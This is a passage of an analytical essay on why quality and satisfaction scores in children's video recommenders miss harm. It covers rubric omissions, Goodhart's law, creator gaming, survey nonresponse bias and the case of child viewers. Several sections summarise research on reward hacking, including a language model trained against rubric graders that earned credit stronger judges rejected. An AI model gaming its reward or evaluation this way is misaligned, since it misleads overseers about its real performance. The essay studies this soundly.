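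*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about any agent that divides limited effort among several kinds of quality. In its model, λ is the degree to which evaluation, rather than the agent's own grasp of the aim, drives the agent's behaviour. A kind of quality that nobody evaluates keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight, or 20% if λ is 0.8. The model suits an animator or a language model better than a recommender, which chooses among finished videos rather than dividing effort between pictures and plot. Wang and Huang also accept that an unmeasured quality is neglected less when it improves along with a measured one.

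### Three faults with different remedies

If disturbing videos score high, the platform needs to know why. The rubric may omit harm, the raters may misjudge it, or the model may predict their ratings badly.

A rubric that omits harm, as YouTube's did in 2017, produces high scores for disturbing videos even when the raters and the model make no errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a single score as a compression of many values, so very different items can receive the same number. No later step can distinguish them by that number alone. The platform has to change the question raters answer, or measure harm separately and use the result in ranking as a weight or a limit. In the worst of the three cases in the table, a harm classifier that caught 40 of the 50 high-scoring disturbing videos, and no harmless ones, would reduce the disturbing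 share from 15.6% to 3.6% without changing the quality score.

Raters can also misjudge harm that the rubric does cover. For example, hurried raters may miss cruelty that appears late in a video. More time, better training and specialist reviewers would help. Adding more raters helps only if they make different mistakes.

Poor prediction is a fault of the model when the raters have scored the disturbing videos correctly but the model gives high scores to similar videos that no rater has seen. Fixing this requires training the model on more of these rare videos. Engineers also need to test it on them separately, because a model that labeled all 1,000 videos harmless would be right 90% of the time while missing all 100 harmful ones.

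Making raters more accurate can increase harm when the flaw is in the rubric. Suppose the rubric omits harm and 50 disturbing videos deserve a high score under it. Suppose also that hurried raters score half of the disturbing videos at random and give 30% of those a high score. Then only 40 disturbing videos score high, and they make up 12.9% of recommendations. If the platform gave its raters more time, their scores would become more accurate and the disturbing share would rise to 15.6%.

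A platform can locate the fault by comparing scores for the same video. If the model's score differs from the raters' score, the fault is in the model. If the raters' score differs from that of a careful panel using the same rubric, the fault is with the raters. If the panel gives the video a high score under the rubric but calls it unsuitable when asked for an overall opinion, the fault is in the rubric.

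Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made two comparisons of this sort with language models. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions while a second model graded its answers against written rubrics, then had three stronger models grade the same answers. On medical questions with a weak original grader, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the rubric points for which the trained model had newly earned credit early in training, and 65% later on. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

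Better grading did not make up for the rubrics' omissions. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions, but judges who gave an overall opinion without them preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also wordier and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being true or avoiding something undesirable. They suggest this imbalance is partly responsible, because listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

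YouTube's 2017 rubric was lopsided in the same way, but the comparison has limits. Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models as judges, though these agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The researchers also did not test whether adding more penalties to the rubrics would solve the problem.

### When an imperfect score is safe to optimise

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its proxy at the expense of its real aim. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a strict test for ruling this out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy passes only if no change to the system's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, can raise the proxy while lowering the true value.

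In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom passes, but one that counts only the attic fails because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Roughly, designers may omit things only if those things together matter no more than any single thing they include. A quality score for children's videos that counts sound mixing but omits harm would therefore pass only if harm mattered no more than sound mixing.

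If the system can choose any policy, including random mixtures of others, an informative proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true value does. When there are only a few policies, such as five versions of a recommender that engineers compare in A/B tests, a safe proxy that is not equivalent to the true value always exists, except in some degenerate cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) excludes these cases in a corrected version of the theorem. The proof does not show how to find a safe proxy.

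Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this test too strict, because a proxy can fail it over one bad possibility that the system never comes near. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true value under an existing system, and they define reward hacking as optimisation that leads to a worse result than that system achieved. By their definition, the score that favours 50 disturbing videos is not a proxy for safety, because it was never positively correlated with safety.

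With a positive correlation, a limited amount of optimisation is safe. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove that

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

Both gains are improvements over the old system, measured in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between proxy and true value under that system. χ² measures how far the new system's choices depart from the old one's. It is zero if the two sets of choices are identical and grows as the new system concentrates on fewer videos.

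In the case where only 10 disturbing videos score high, suppose the old system recommends all 1,000 videos equally often. If the new one recommends all 280 high scorers equally often, χ² is about 2.6, the subtracted term is zero, and the bound guarantees the whole improvement from 10% to 3.6%. If the new system recommends only 20 of the 280, χ² rises to 49 and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. All 10 disturbing videos could be among those 20, making up half of what children see. The bound also applies only if the old system sometimes recommended every video that the new one recommends, so it doesn't cover newly uploaded videos.

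*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a related result as "Goldilocks' Law". A sufficiently capable system that optimises a flawed proxy will cause a catastrophe, but optimising the same kind of proxy can improve outcomes if the system's capabilities are limited enough.

Safety at the top of a list also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a bell curve. When huge errors are more common than hugely valuable items, a higher score can go with a lower value among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the target. When both follow bell curves and the target varies more than the error, the proxy becomes less informative among the highest scores, but the target still improves.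 In another of their examples, huge errors tend to accompany low value, and the target falls towards its minimum.

A five-star survey limits the error in any one answer, but the error in watch time has no such limit, since a video can play for hours in an empty room. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how often such extreme errors occur in real applications.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising departures from the old system prevented reward hacking in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in a language model trained with human feedback. Liu and colleagues trained systems to do well under the worst true objective consistent with the known correlation, which improved worst-case results in five test environments. To apply either method to children's safety, a platform would have to know how its score correlates with harm, which means having people check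 a sample of videos for harm. When harm is rare, the sample must be large. If one video in 1,000 is disturbing, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one, too few to show whether disturbing videos tend to score high.

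## Theory: how creators and viewers respond to a score

On a real platform, the set of videos changes as creators find out what earns recommendations and make more of it. This introduces the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Viewers change too, because what they watch affects what they want next.

In one case of the earlier example with 1,000 children's videos, 50 of the 320 high-scoring videos (15.6%) are disturbing. If creators notice that polish is enough to earn a recommendation and upload 100 more polished but disturbing videos, 150 of the 420 high-scoring videos (35.7%) would be disturbing. A child who watches 20 recommended videos would then see about seven disturbing ones instead of about three, even though the raters and the model are as accurate as before.

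A reward for polish does damage when it attracts makers of disturbing videos more strongly than it attracts other creators. If 540 polished, harmless videos arrived along with the 100 disturbing ones, the share of disturbing videos would stay at 15.6%. The reward might attract makers of disturbing videos more strongly, because borrowed characters and reusable animation made many of the 2017 videos cheap to produce.

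### Choosing weights when producers respond

Milli and colleagues study how a platform should weight clicks, likes and other behaviours if producers adapt to the weights. In their model, two producers compete for one viewer, who on reflection would value one producer's item more than the other's. For each behaviour and each item, the platform has a prediction made up of four parts:

prediction = true value + bias + noise + effort

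Bias is the viewer's tendency to click or like an item for reasons other than its value. Noise is the error that comes from training a model on limited data. Effort is whatever the producer does to inflate these behaviours, such as writing a clickbait title. The platform ranks the two items by a weighted sum of its predictions of these behaviours. The viewer's utility is the probability that the better item comes first. A producer's utility is the probability of coming first minus a term that rises with the square of the producer's effort.

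A behaviour is "value-faithful" if the viewer does it much more for the better item than for the worse one. Likes are more faithful than clicks, because people click on many things they turn out not to value. The best weights for the viewer are proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction

Suppose, with invented numbers, that survey answers have a faithfulness of 4 and a variance of 8, because few people answer surveys, while watch time has a faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 1. The weights are then 0.5 for surveys and 2 for watch time, so watch time gets four times the weight despite being less faithful. With these weights, the platform ranks the better item first 95.8% of the time. If it ignored noise and weighted by faithfulness alone, it would do so only 89.1% of the time. Netflix similarly came to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it, because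 it had more viewing data.

This formula could give little weight to parents' reports of harm to children, because those reports are likely to be faithful but scarce, and therefore noisy. It also treats all wrong orderings as equally bad, so ranking a cruel cartoon above a gentle one counts the same as ranking a dull cartoon above a good one.

Producers put more effort into inflating a behaviour if it carries more weight or is easier to inflate. Since the two producers find each behaviour equally hard to inflate and compete for the same prize, they make the same effort, and the items rank as they would have if neither had tried. The best weights for the viewer therefore don't depend on how easy each behaviour is to inflate. The producers, however, waste their effort keeping up with each other, and they do better when the weights favour behaviours that are hard to inflate. They have little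 reason to inflate anything if noise makes the ranking mostly luck, or if there is so little noise that a small amount of inflation rarely changes the order.

The cancellation is reassuring for viewers, but it rests on assumptions that children's video may not meet. Milli and colleagues point out that it fails if effort changes how good the item is. A creator who adds screams and chases to hold a child's attention changes the video as well as its score. The model also gives both producers the same costs and has no newcomers, so it leaves out the 100 extra uploads.

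To test the formula, Milli and colleagues used data on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They treated the "love" reaction as the measure of value and ranked each month's links in 2017 with weights estimated from the month before. Their weights produced more value by this measure than Facebook's own weights or weights based on faithfulness alone. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites, though the formula was not designed to improve either. The test used past data, so publishers had no chance to respond to the new weights.

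Publishers did respond to Facebook's weights outside the test. According to a leaked company document, political parties in Europe felt a change to the algorithm had forced them to "skew negative" in their posts.

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who can both improve their content and game the score. Quality and tricks both raise engagement. Tricks take less effort, but they annoy viewers, who leave if a video is worse than their alternatives. A creator who uses more tricks must therefore add more quality to keep the audience. In equilibrium, quality and tricks rise together, so the model would predict polished videos full of attention-grabbing tricks. Immorlica and colleagues found the same correlation between quality and tricks in a set of Twitter posts.

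In the model, average viewing quality can also fall when tricks become harder to use, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them. Viewers can even be worse off than if the platform had picked at random from the videos they were willing to watch. These results assume that viewers leave when a video is not worth watching. If a small child stays anyway, creators can use the tricks without the compensating quality.

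### Rewarding one task out of several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a similar problem in employment, where a worker divides attention among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave pupils the answers to a state test.

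Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. Their example is a builder remodeling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how careful the builder is, and without care the job is worthless. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it between speed and care as the owner asks. If the owner offers any bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the builder moves every hour to speed and the job loses its value. The result holds even if the builder does not mind financial risk.

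On a video platform, the audience a creator gains from a high score works like a bonus. If the score rewards editing and sound but not a gentle plot, a creator with limited time has reason to spend less of it on the plot. The agreed fee a broadcaster pays a studio for a series is closer to a fixed wage. A platform that cannot measure harm might do better to leave production quality out of its ranking than to reward it alone.

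The case against rewarding polish is weaker if polishing a video also makes it easier to keep it safe for children. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus for the measured task is larger when work on it makes the unmeasured task easier, and smaller when that work takes attention away from the unmeasured task. A studio that reviews each scene to improve the editing may also notice a frightening moment, but a creator who assembles videos from stock animations does no such review.

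Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe ways to protect an unmeasured task without paying for it. An employer can restrict activities that compete with the task. Similarly, a platform could restrict borrowed characters or titles stuffed with keywords, which are easier to detect than cruelty. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. On a platform, creators would then compete on polish while reviewers checked for harm. But the reviewers' pay should not depend on speed, or they too would have a reason to neglect what isn't measured. In 2017 YouTube's raters worked under time pressure, and one of them admitted to assigning scores at random.

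### A viewer who wants two different things

The models so far assume that viewers know what is worth watching. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops that assumption but still assumes that the platform means well. It compares the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing guests empty it. The guests may have loved the crisps, or they may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

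Their viewer has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. After each video, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if it does, the viewer carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It remains interested after each video with probability q, and until its interest ends, each video gives it an average value of v. Each video also costs it W, the value of whatever else the viewer could have been doing. The expected benefit of a visit and the expected number of videos watched are

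benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the videos the viewer wanted, and the second covers those the viewer watched afterwards on impulse. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Chance of impulsive viewing (p) | Chance of continued interest (q) | Videos watched | Benefit to the viewer |
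|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have sessions of the same length, but one viewer gains nothing and the other gains as much as anyone in the table. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these viewers apart, even with an A/B test, because both changes would appear to double engagement. If the platform keeps making its videos harder to stop watching, engagement rises until the viewer's benefit reaches zero, and then the viewer abruptly quits.

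Kleinberg and colleagues also identify when engagement is a poor guide to benefit. If the most engaging selection of videos differs from the most beneficial one, it must either be harder to stop watching or hold the viewer's interest for longer with less value per video, as a needlessly long tutorial does. If no video is very hard to stop watching and all are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. A platform can investigate which situation it is in by comparing session lengths with survey answers. Satisfaction that rises with session length and then falls suggests that the videos are valuable but hard to stop watching.

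Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, suggest a remedy that does not require measuring benefit. The platform first recommends a mix of popular and niche items, then learns about each person from what they choose. In their model, a sufficiently patient platform nearly maximizes both benefit and engagement. Relying on choices is a weakness, however, if viewers choose on impulse.

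Viewers can also try to correct the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-selves model to a viewer who refuses tempting videos in order to train the algorithm. Suppose a tempting video leads to 30 minutes of viewing and a worthwhile one to 10. The viewer has to turn down the tempting kind more than two-thirds of the time before the worthwhile kind brings the platform more viewing. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so this strategy benefits only viewers who plan far enough ahead. Other viewers end up serving the algorithm's objective. A small deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead viewers need to plan.

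### Whose judgement counts when the viewer is four

A four-year-old is unlikely to train a recommendation algorithm by refusing videos. The two-selves model fits a family better if the parent is the reflective self, who opens the app and decides when to delete it, and the child is the impulsive self, who keeps watching. But the model assumes that the reflective self knows the average value of the videos and takes over whenever the impulse lapses. A parent in another room can't do either, so the platform's data reflect only the child's impulses.

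Research on "multistakeholder" recommendation starts from the idea that people other than the viewer have an interest in what is recommended. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) includes creators, the platform, and the people an item is about among these stakeholders. In an example about schools, *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) treats pupils as the direct users, parents as "downstream stakeholders" who may want to check the material, and school managers as a third party that sets rules. Identifying these groups does not settle whose interests should take priority when they disagree.

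The argument for relying on children's judgment is that they are the ones watching. Adults can be poor judges of what children enjoy or understand. *Data-Driven Interaction Review of an Ed-Tech Application* (2018) warns that adult designers' intuitions may be wrong and that children's interests and abilities change dramatically within a few years. Children's choices are also the only evidence that arrives continuously. These choices are good evidence of what holds their attention, but children may keep watching something frightening and cannot be expected to foresee that it will give them nightmares.

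Parents know their child and deal with the consequences of what the child watches. *Multi-stakeholder Recommendation and its Connection to Multi-sided Fairness* (2019) argues that a system recommending courses to students should take account of parents' preferences because the costs and demands involve parents too. The argument is stronger for a child too young to choose a course. Yet parents differ about what is suitable, and a parent who is not watching has often seen only the title and thumbnail. A parent who needs half an hour to cook dinner may also rate a video highly because it kept the child quiet, in which case the rating, like watch time, reflects how well the video held the child's attention.

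A specialist in child development can watch the whole video, apply the same standard to every family's recommendations and recognise risks that a parent might miss. YouTube already relies on doctors in this way for health videos. But specialists cannot know what frightens a particular child, and for most uploads the platform would have to rely on a model's prediction of their judgement.

The three opinions should be used to answer separate questions rather than averaged. If a child gives a cartoon five stars and a parent gives it one, the average is three, the same as for a cartoon that both find mediocre. Specialists could set a harm limit that high ratings cannot override, parents could tighten it for their own family, and the child's choices could rank the remaining videos. The child would then have the least power over safety and the most over enjoyment, which matches what each person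 is in a position to know.

### Harmless recommendations that change tastes

Even a perfect harm limit would leave one route to harm open. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a system that never recommends anything harmful. At each step, the user either accepts a recommendation or finds something independently, and some of what is available elsewhere is harmful. The chance of a harmful choice is

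harm = (1 − c) × h

where c is the chance that the user accepts a recommendation and h is the chance that an independent choice is harmful. The system tries to maximise c − λ × harm, where λ sets how heavily harm counts.

If tastes are fixed, the penalty does not change which items are recommended. The objective can be rewritten as (1 + λh) × c − λh, and since recommendations cannot affect h, the best policy is to maximise c whatever the value of λ. A platform could therefore report that it had added a large penalty for harm while recommending the same items as before.

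In the full model, each item a person chooses shifts their tastes towards it, while their original tastes pull them back. This makes h depend on what the system recommends. Suppose a child accepts a thrilling but harmless cartoon 90% of the time and a gentle one 80% of the time, and that 5% of the child's independent choices are harmful. The thrilling cartoon has both a higher acceptance rate and a lower chance of harm, 0.5% against 1%. Now suppose that watching thrilling cartoons gives the child a taste for violent ones, so that 30% of independent choices are harmful. The chance of harm from recommending the thrilling cartoon rises to 3%, and with λ at 10 the gentle cartoon scores higher, at 0.7 against 0.6.

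In the model, the harmful items are outside the platform, but the reasoning also applies to videos that a platform excludes from recommendations but leaves in search. Bridle found the violent Peppa Pig imitation by searching. Even careful ratings of individual videos would miss this kind of harm, because every recommended video would correctly receive a clean score.

A step-by-step method chooses the best recommendations for the user's current tastes, works out how those tastes will change, and repeats. Chee and colleagues prove that this can fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy, because each round ignores the harm penalty. Their own method adjusts recommendations and tastes together. They tested it on film ratings from 100 users in each of five genres, counting a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes.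 For science fiction, the chance of a harmful choice was 3.7%, compared with 5.4% for a system that treated tastes as fixed, and acceptance of recommendations rose from 74.9% to 81.2%. For fantasy, the chance of a harmful choice was 3.4% with both their method and the step-by-step one.

Chee and colleagues used real ratings but simulated the changes in taste, assuming that people's tastes always move towards what they watch. A child frightened by one cartoon might instead avoid similar ones. To use the method, a platform would have to measure how a video changes what children look for afterwards. Neither a rater's score nor a survey about the video just watched can measure that.

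## Studies of viewer surveys: what a satisfaction score measures and misses

A satisfaction survey is the most direct way to learn what a viewer thought of a video, but few people answer one. Engineers at Google, TikTok, Meta and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, have published accounts of who answers, how they correct for those who don't, and how they train ranking models on the few answers they get. These accounts show that platforms are getting better at predicting satisfaction. They are much weaker evidence that a satisfied answer means the video was good for the viewer, especially when the viewer is a small child.

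### Satisfied viewers answer more often

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) studied an unnamed large commercial recommender at Google in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*. The recommender's survey asks users to rate something they recently watched or read, and about 2% of those who see the survey respond. They found that response rates were higher where ratings were higher, so a model trained on the raw answers learns mainly from satisfied users.

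The size of the error depends on how much the silent differ from the rest. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) defines nonresponse bias as the average for the whole population minus the average for those who answered. If r is the proportion who answer, this works out as

bias = (1 − r) × (average of those who did not answer − average of those who did)

At a response rate of 2%, the first factor is 0.98, so the estimate is off by almost the whole difference between the two groups. Sending out more surveys at the same response rate makes the estimate more precise but no less biased.

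Christakopoulou and colleagues correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, which counts each answer in inverse proportion to the chance of receiving it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform surveys 10,000 regular viewers, 90% of whom are satisfied, and 10,000 occasional viewers, 50% of whom are satisfied:

| Viewers | Share who answer | Answers | Satisfied answers | Weight of each answer |
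|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4% | 400 | 360 | 1 / 0.04 = 25 |
| Occasional | 1% | 100 | 50 | 1 / 0.01 = 100 |

The true satisfaction rate is 70%. The raw answers give 410 out of 500, or 82%. The weighted answers give (360 × 25 + 50 × 100) out of 20,000, which is 70%.

Response probabilities differ between people and videos, so Google has to estimate them. Its neural network has two outputs that share their lower layers. One predicts the rating, and the other predicts whether the person will answer. The second output learns from every survey shown, including the 98% that people ignored. It learned poorly at first because so few surveys were answered, so the engineers trained it on equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys, then rescaled its predictions to match the actual response rates.

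With weighting, a few answers from people who rarely respond can swing the whole estimate. The engineers therefore limited the weights to the range set by the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response rates. In the example, capping the weights at 50 would give an estimate of 76.7%, which is steadier than the fully weighted figure but still too high.

In tests on past data, the weighted model made smaller errors for people who were unlikely to answer and did no worse for the others. In a live A/B test, unsatisfying engagement fell significantly overall. It fell most in the groups with the lowest response rates and rose slightly in the group with the highest. The researchers assigned users to these groups at random before sorting the groups by response rate, so some of the difference between groups may be due to chance.

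TikTok uses a similar correction. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts who will submit a survey, largely from how many that person has submitted before. Given one video that its viewer disliked and one that its viewer did not, the satisfaction model gave the disliked video a higher predicted chance of dislike 74% of the time without weighting and 77% with it. Among the quarter of users least likely to answer, weighting raised this figure from 71% to 86%. The average prediction improved little, going from 6% too high to 5% too low.

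All these tests can compare predictions with answers only for viewers who responded. Weighting assumes that among people who look alike to the model, the satisfied and the dissatisfied are equally likely to respond. Suppose that satisfied occasional viewers answer 1.5% of the time and dissatisfied ones 0.5%. The group still supplies 100 answers, but 75 of them are satisfied, and the weighted estimate of satisfaction is 82.5% when the true figure is 70%. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) calls setting these probabilities a major unsolved challenge. Yu and colleagues add that some users may answer at random. Weighting could make that problem worse, because a random answer from someone who rarely responds counts for more than a considered answer from a frequent respondent.

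### How Kuaishou trains on very few answers

Kuaishou's system, EASQ, addresses the scarcity of survey responses rather than response bias. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small panel at the bottom of a playing video that shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The viewer can tap Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain without interrupting playback. The Uncertain option is for viewers without a clear opinion, so that they don't have to invent one. The panel appears only after the viewer has watched for 7 seconds or reached the halfway point.

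Kuaishou shows the survey on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of those surveys, which gives fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. A billion views would produce fewer than 100,000 answers, which is enough to estimate average satisfaction but sparse for predicting how each viewer will respond to each video. Answers about rare kinds of video are sparser still. If one view in 1,000 were of a disturbing cartoon, and people answered at the usual rate, a billion views would yield fewer than 100 answers about such cartoons.

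Surveys would have little effect on a model trained on all the data together, because clicks and minutes watched would far outnumber them. EASQ therefore gives the surveys their own parameters. The main network turns facts about the viewer and the candidate videos into a list of numbers, h. A small add-on beside it holds the survey parameters. It is built with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from language models that leaves a large table of weights unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin tables. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so a modest amount of data can train it.

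The system adds the correction to h and passes the sum to two branches. The main branch learns to predict behaviour, and the satisfaction branch learns to rank videos with better survey answers higher. The engineers block part of the training in each branch, so behaviour data cannot change the correction and the satisfaction branch cannot change the main network.

So far the survey answers influence the main ranking only through the correction. To strengthen their influence, Li and colleagues adapt direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses. It uses pairs of videos in which one received a better survey answer than the other. If y is the main branch's score, s is the satisfaction branch's score, and + and − mark the better and worse video, then

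loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(y⁺ / y⁻) − log(s⁺ / s⁻)])

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and training tries to make the loss small. Suppose the satisfaction branch scores the two videos 0.8 and 0.2, while the main branch gives both 0.5. The loss is 0.76. If the main branch moves to 0.8 and 0.2 as well, the loss drops to 0.69, and at 0.9 and 0.1 it drops to 0.65. The main branch therefore learns to favour the better-rated video, and the push is stronger the further it lags behind the satisfaction branch.

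The usual version of this method measures progress against a frozen copy of an older model. Kuaishou instead measures it against the satisfaction branch, which keeps learning as new answers arrive. Only the main branch's score determines what viewers see.

When the engineers removed parts of the system in tests, the ranking suffered most without the LoRA correction. Giving the preference loss more weight helped up to a point, after which it crowded out what the model had learned from behaviour. They then ran a seven-day A/B test on 5.1% of the main traffic, in two settings within the app:

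| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Satisfaction and watch time both rose in this test, so Kuaishou did not have to sacrifice one for the other. But survey answers were used both to train the system and to help evaluate it, so the gain in satisfied answers is weaker evidence than a gain on an independent measure would be. The test also did not measure harm, so a system that spread more disturbing videos to viewers who enjoyed them could have produced the same results.

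Predictions of individual answers are also still rough. According to Meta, Facebook's survey-based model was right 63.2% of the time when it predicted that a Reel would match a viewer's interests, and it identified 66.1% of the Reels that did match. The corresponding figures for the rule of thumb it replaced were 48.3% and 45.4%.

### Viewers who turn away at once

Kuaishou's trigger has a sensible purpose, since someone who has seen two seconds of a video can hardly judge it. But the survey never reaches people who disliked a video enough to swipe past it immediately. Suppose 100 people start a video, 40 leave within a few seconds, and 48 of the remaining 60 are satisfied. If all 60 answered the survey, the satisfaction score would be 80%, although only 48 of the original 100 were satisfied.

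Inverse propensity weighting cannot correct this gap because viewers who left had no chance of being surveyed, so there are no answers from people like them to weight more heavily. EASQ still learns from their behaviour, but a quick exit looks the same whether the viewer was bored or frightened. If a cartoon scares some children away in the first few seconds, the survey will reach only the children who stayed. Google's survey has a similar limitation because it asks about items that people have recently consumed.

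Meta has shown that a platform can also survey people who skip a video. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) placed surveys at random after recommended videos on a large social media platform, whether the person had watched, engaged with or skipped the video. The survey included a playable thumbnail to remind people what they were rating. An answer about a skipped video may rest on a brief impression, but it distinguishes between reasons for leaving that look the same in behavioural data.

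### Checking a survey against behaviour

To validate their survey, Li and colleagues compared its answers with what the same people did. Likes, viewing time and similar signals were above people's usual levels on videos they called satisfying and below them on videos they called dissatisfying. Li and colleagues conclude that the answers are reliable enough to train on.

Checking survey answers against viewing behaviour rules out the worst case, in which people tap the panel at random. It shows little about whether the survey serves its purpose of correcting viewing data where that data is misleading. The useful answers are those that disagree with behaviour, such as "dissatisfied" from somebody who watched to the end. If answers and behaviour always agreed, the survey would pass the check perfectly but add no information. They would also agree in the case that matters most for child safety,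 where a child watches a cruel cartoon to the end and taps "satisfied".

A second Kuaishou paper, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reverses the comparison by treating EASQ's survey answers as an approximation of the truth and measuring how far behaviour departs from them. Its model gives each video a predicted score and a level of uncertainty, which is high when behavioural signals conflict, for example when a video ranks high for watch time but low for likes. Across 3 million samples, this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the behaviour-based and survey-based rankings, so behaviour tended to match the surveys less well when its signals conflicted.

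That finding is useful to engineers because it shows where extra training effort should go. When Shao and colleagues gave uncertain pairs of videos more weight, a standard measure of how well the top five recommendations matched survey answers rose by 8.7% over EASQ alone. But together the two papers are circular as evidence about the target, because one uses behaviour to validate the survey and the other uses the survey to assess behaviour. Neither compares the answers with anything outside the app, such as how viewers feel about their viewing a week later.

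Bakhshi and colleagues used a broader set of checks. They collected 63,708 answers from people in 18 countries about how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. These answers had a correlation of 0.63 with whether people said a video was worth their time, and 0.58 with how well they said it matched their interests. They overlapped little with likes, watch time and other engagement signals, which is better evidence than Kuaishou's that a survey can supply new information.

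The researchers also tested whether each question helped predict if a person would come back the next day. The question about returning raised prediction accuracy from 78% to 83%, while the questions about time well spent and interests made no significant difference. A company that picked its survey by this test would choose the one that best predicts return visits, which are a goal of the platform but only sometimes of the viewer. A child who finds an app hard to put down is also likely to come back. Bakhshi and colleagues checked the wording of their question in interviews with eight adults.

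### Satisfied with a harmful video

Even if a platform knew exactly how satisfied each viewer would be with each video, it would not know which videos were safe to recommend. Flat-earth videos, for example, have satisfied viewers. In its 2021 account of its recommendation system, YouTube says that clicks, watch time and surveys work well for music and entertainment, but that its responsibilities to users and society can take priority over them.

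In the same article, YouTube reports that borderline videos satisfy only a very small portion of its viewers and that many people find them upsetting. The problem can still be serious, because a recommender predicts satisfaction for each viewer separately. If 2% of viewers would give flat-earth videos five stars, the average rating would be poor, but a system that predicted ratings perfectly would identify the 2% to show them to. Correcting for response bias makes such a system better at finding those viewers but doesn't change its objective.

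Surveys can still reduce harm when viewers dislike the harmful videos. When Bakhshi and colleagues added predicted survey answers to the ranking in a 14-day A/B test, the prevalence of content that users reported fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%, even though the survey had asked only about returning. These gains depend on people recognising a bad video and objecting to it, as adults often do. Some platforms, such as TikTok, also ask viewers directly whether a video was inappropriate, but this also depends on the viewer recognising that it was.

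### Children as survey respondents

Research in other fields suggests that young children answer surveys like these poorly. In *Enhancing validity, reliability and participation in self-reported health outcome measurement*, Coombes, Bristowe and colleagues (2021) reviewed 81 studies of how children report on their own health. They concluded that children under 5 cannot report on it validly and reliably. Children up to 7 think in opposites and need questions with two answer options, while those over 8 can use a scale with three.

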